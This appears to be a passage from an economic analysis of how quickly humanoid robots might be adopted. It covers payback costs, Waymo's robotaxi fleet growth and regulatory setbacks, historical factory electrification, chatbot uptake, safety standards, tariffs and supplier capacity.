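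A humanoid might avoid more of these costs because it can use tools and workstations made for people. Suppose integration costs only $10,000 for the $30,000 robot in the less favourable case above, which saves its owner about $26,000 a year. The owner then recovers the total cost in about 18 months, six months before the robot wears out. If the robot also had to work behind a $12,000 fence, recovering the cost would take the full two years and leave no profit. The owner could reuse the fence for the next robot, but the first purchase would be hard to justify. A rule that requires fences could remove much of the advantage of a human-shaped robot.

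Buyers may also wait for cheaper machines. If general AI is going to cut the cost of a workstation from $100,000 to $73,000 within a year, waiting until then saves $27,000 on the purchase. An employer who would save $50,000 a year by using the workstation is better off buying now, but one who would save only $20,000 is better off waiting. Rapid progress in robots could delay some orders while making robots more attractive to other buyers.

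### Robotaxis as a test

A robotaxi already does a whole human job, and its customers don't have to install anything. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

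The table uses news reports and the sizes of Waymo's recalls, which give a rough count of its cars. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the recalls, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives the targets.

| Date | Waymo vehicles | US cities |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 3,000 | – |
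| June 2026 | nearly 3,900 | 10 |
| November 2026 | about 4,000 | 15 |
| End of 2026 (target) | 8,000 | – |
| End of 2027 (target) | 20,000 | – |

Waymo's fleet grew at a rate of about 1.4-fold a year from December to October, when it had about 4,000 cars. It would have to grow about fourfold a year to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company will put part of the $5 billion it has just borrowed toward this expansion.

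The service is less widespread than the number of cities suggests. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver.

A shortage of vehicles is the least likely reason for the slow growth. Waymo fits its equipment to other companies' cars, and even 20,000 cars would be a tiny order for the car industry. Software has been a more obvious obstacle. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways because its cars had trouble with construction zones, and it recalled about 3,800 cars after some drove into floodwater, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). It returned to freeways at the end of July. On 11 November, after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone, California banned it from the state's freeways until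 it could show it had fixed the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too.

In New York, the obstacle to robotaxis is state law, which requires a licensed driver with a hand on the wheel. The governor proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 for lack of support, after drivers' groups opposed it (Newsmax, *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion*, 2026). *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reports that the city's mayor, taxi lobby and unions were still keeping Waymo out in June. The law has not changed, even though Waymo says its cars have 13 times fewer collisions that cause injuries than human drivers on the same routes.

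The evidence on demand is mixed. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that tens of thousands of people had signed up before Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Rides fell by 3% while miles rose by 18%. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or sent cars to prepare new areas. September was still its busiest month in the state, with 1.53 million rides.

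Software and regulatory permission therefore seem to have set the pace, and their effects are hard to separate because regulators react to software faults. Waymo's cars are quite reliable by the standards of today's robots. Remote staff helped them 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about one request every ten hours, similar to a robot that succeeds at 99% of its five-minute tasks. Waymo runs about 4,000 cars at this level of reliability, four years after the first driverless rides in San Francisco.

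Robots are easier to introduce in a warehouse than on a public road, because the owner can keep people away from them and a robot that can't handle a situation can usually just stop. So warehouse robots could spread much faster than robotaxis once they worked well. But thousands of Waymo's cars had the same faults at the same time, and a million humanoids running the same AI model could too. A cautious employer might keep enough human staff to continue operating if the robots failed, which would reduce the savings.

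### Electric motors and chatbots

Electric power took far longer to change factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

Factories of the time had one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was organized. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Many owners waited until their old buildings and engines wore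 out. Factory productivity began to rise quickly only in the 1920s.

Replacing a worker on an existing line with a humanoid is a little like replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor. An employer can do it quickly because nothing else has to change, but the line keeps a pace and layout meant for people. A factory designed for robots might have no aisles or lighting and might not need humanoids. General AI could design such a factory in days, but owners would still have reason to keep their working plants for years. The first wave of robots could therefore arrive well before most of the productivity gains.

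Chatbots spread much faster because a worker can try one in a browser without asking an engineer, and can stop using it the next day at no cost. In late 2023, 3.7% of American businesses used AI to produce goods and services (The Star, *AI use by businesses is small but growing rapidly*, 2024). By May 2026, 19.8% used AI, though part of the rise may come from a broader survey question (Digital Watch, *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*). In the EU, the share of firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025 (Business Forum, *Romanian companies fall behind on AI usage, says Eurostat*, 2025).

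The U.S. Census Bureau found the same contrast in when firms adopted each technology. Of the firms using AI in 2022, 68% had started in the previous two years, while robot adoption had stayed roughly level since 2016.

Getting the first robot into a building is the slow part of adoption. Even software can be slow to spread. More than three years after ChatGPT came out, four-fifths of American businesses reported not using AI. For a machine that costs $30,000 and has to work next to people, reaching a fifth of firms within three years would be very fast.

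### Rules that could slow or steer adoption

Engineers usually make an industrial arm safe by cutting its power when someone comes too close. A humanoid on legs needs power to stay upright, so cutting it could make an 80 kg robot fall on that person. The international standards body ISO has been working on a separate standard for robots that have to balance. Without an accepted standard, a buyer must make its own safety case or keep people out of the robot's area, which brings back the cost of safety fencing. Humanoids with a stable wheeled base avoid much of this problem, so they could win the first large orders.

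When a robot hurts someone, it may also be unclear who should pay: the company that made the body, the one that trained the AI, the engineer who set it up or the employer. *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) repeats IFR's observation that this uncertainty has led to calls for clear legal rules. Insurers need data to price a risk, and they have very little on humanoids working among people. Large companies can cover their own losses until the data exist, which gives them another head start over small ones.

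Workers can also slow adoption. New York's drivers kept robotaxis out by persuading politicians, and some Tesla employees refused to record the movements that would train Optimus. The IFR advises employers to involve their staff when they introduce robots. That advice suits robots that fill jobs nobody wants, but following it would probably do less to calm workers who expected robots to replace most of them.

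Trade limits could matter more than any of these in the United States, because Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids on sale. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department began an investigation, which can lead to tariffs, into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. SemiAnalysis found that a robot arm costs 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. If the same were true of humanoids, a $30,000 robot would cost $66,000, and replacing an hour of human work in the less favourable case would cost about $39.50 instead of $24.50. The robot would then cost more than a $30-an-hour worker, so a ban on Chinese robots could delay American adoption even if it helped American robot makers.

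China's government, by contrast, is promoting robots. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to the industrial system, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Local governments have also bought humanoids for centres that collect training data. Such purchases give makers and their suppliers a reason to expand before private buyers are ready, much as wartime orders did. But they are poor evidence of what factories want, and a supplier that expanded to meet them could lose its market once the training centres had enough robots.

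### How slow buyers would affect suppliers

Even if most firms adopted humanoids slowly, the rest could buy all those made in the first few years, because early production would be small. The United States has about 890 companies with 10,000 or more employees. If each bought 1,000 humanoids, they would buy about 890,000 in total, several times the world's likely output in 2027.

The greater danger is that suppliers would not see the demand coming. Suppose 50,000 employers could each use 50 capable robots, but each first tests two for a year. They would order 100,000 robots in the first year, which existing factories could make. If half the tests went well, orders would jump to 1.2 million in the second year. Reducer makers that waited for those orders before buying grinding machines might not deliver in large numbers until the third or fourth year, even though the robots were good enough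 from the start.

The shortage could then mislead suppliers into expanding too little. Employers facing a long wait might order from two robot makers and later cancel one order. A reducer maker that had seen chip companies worry about overbuilding would have good reason to distrust a sudden rise in orders, and might add less capacity than buyers needed.

Large buyers could shorten the delay by placing conditional orders. A warehouse company might test 20 robots and agree in advance to buy 5,000 if the test robots worked for a set number of hours without help. Robot makers could use such contracts to give their own suppliers firmer orders. Leasing would also help, because an employer who can return a robot needs less time to decide. The robot maker would then carry the risk, however, and would need enough money to survive many returns.
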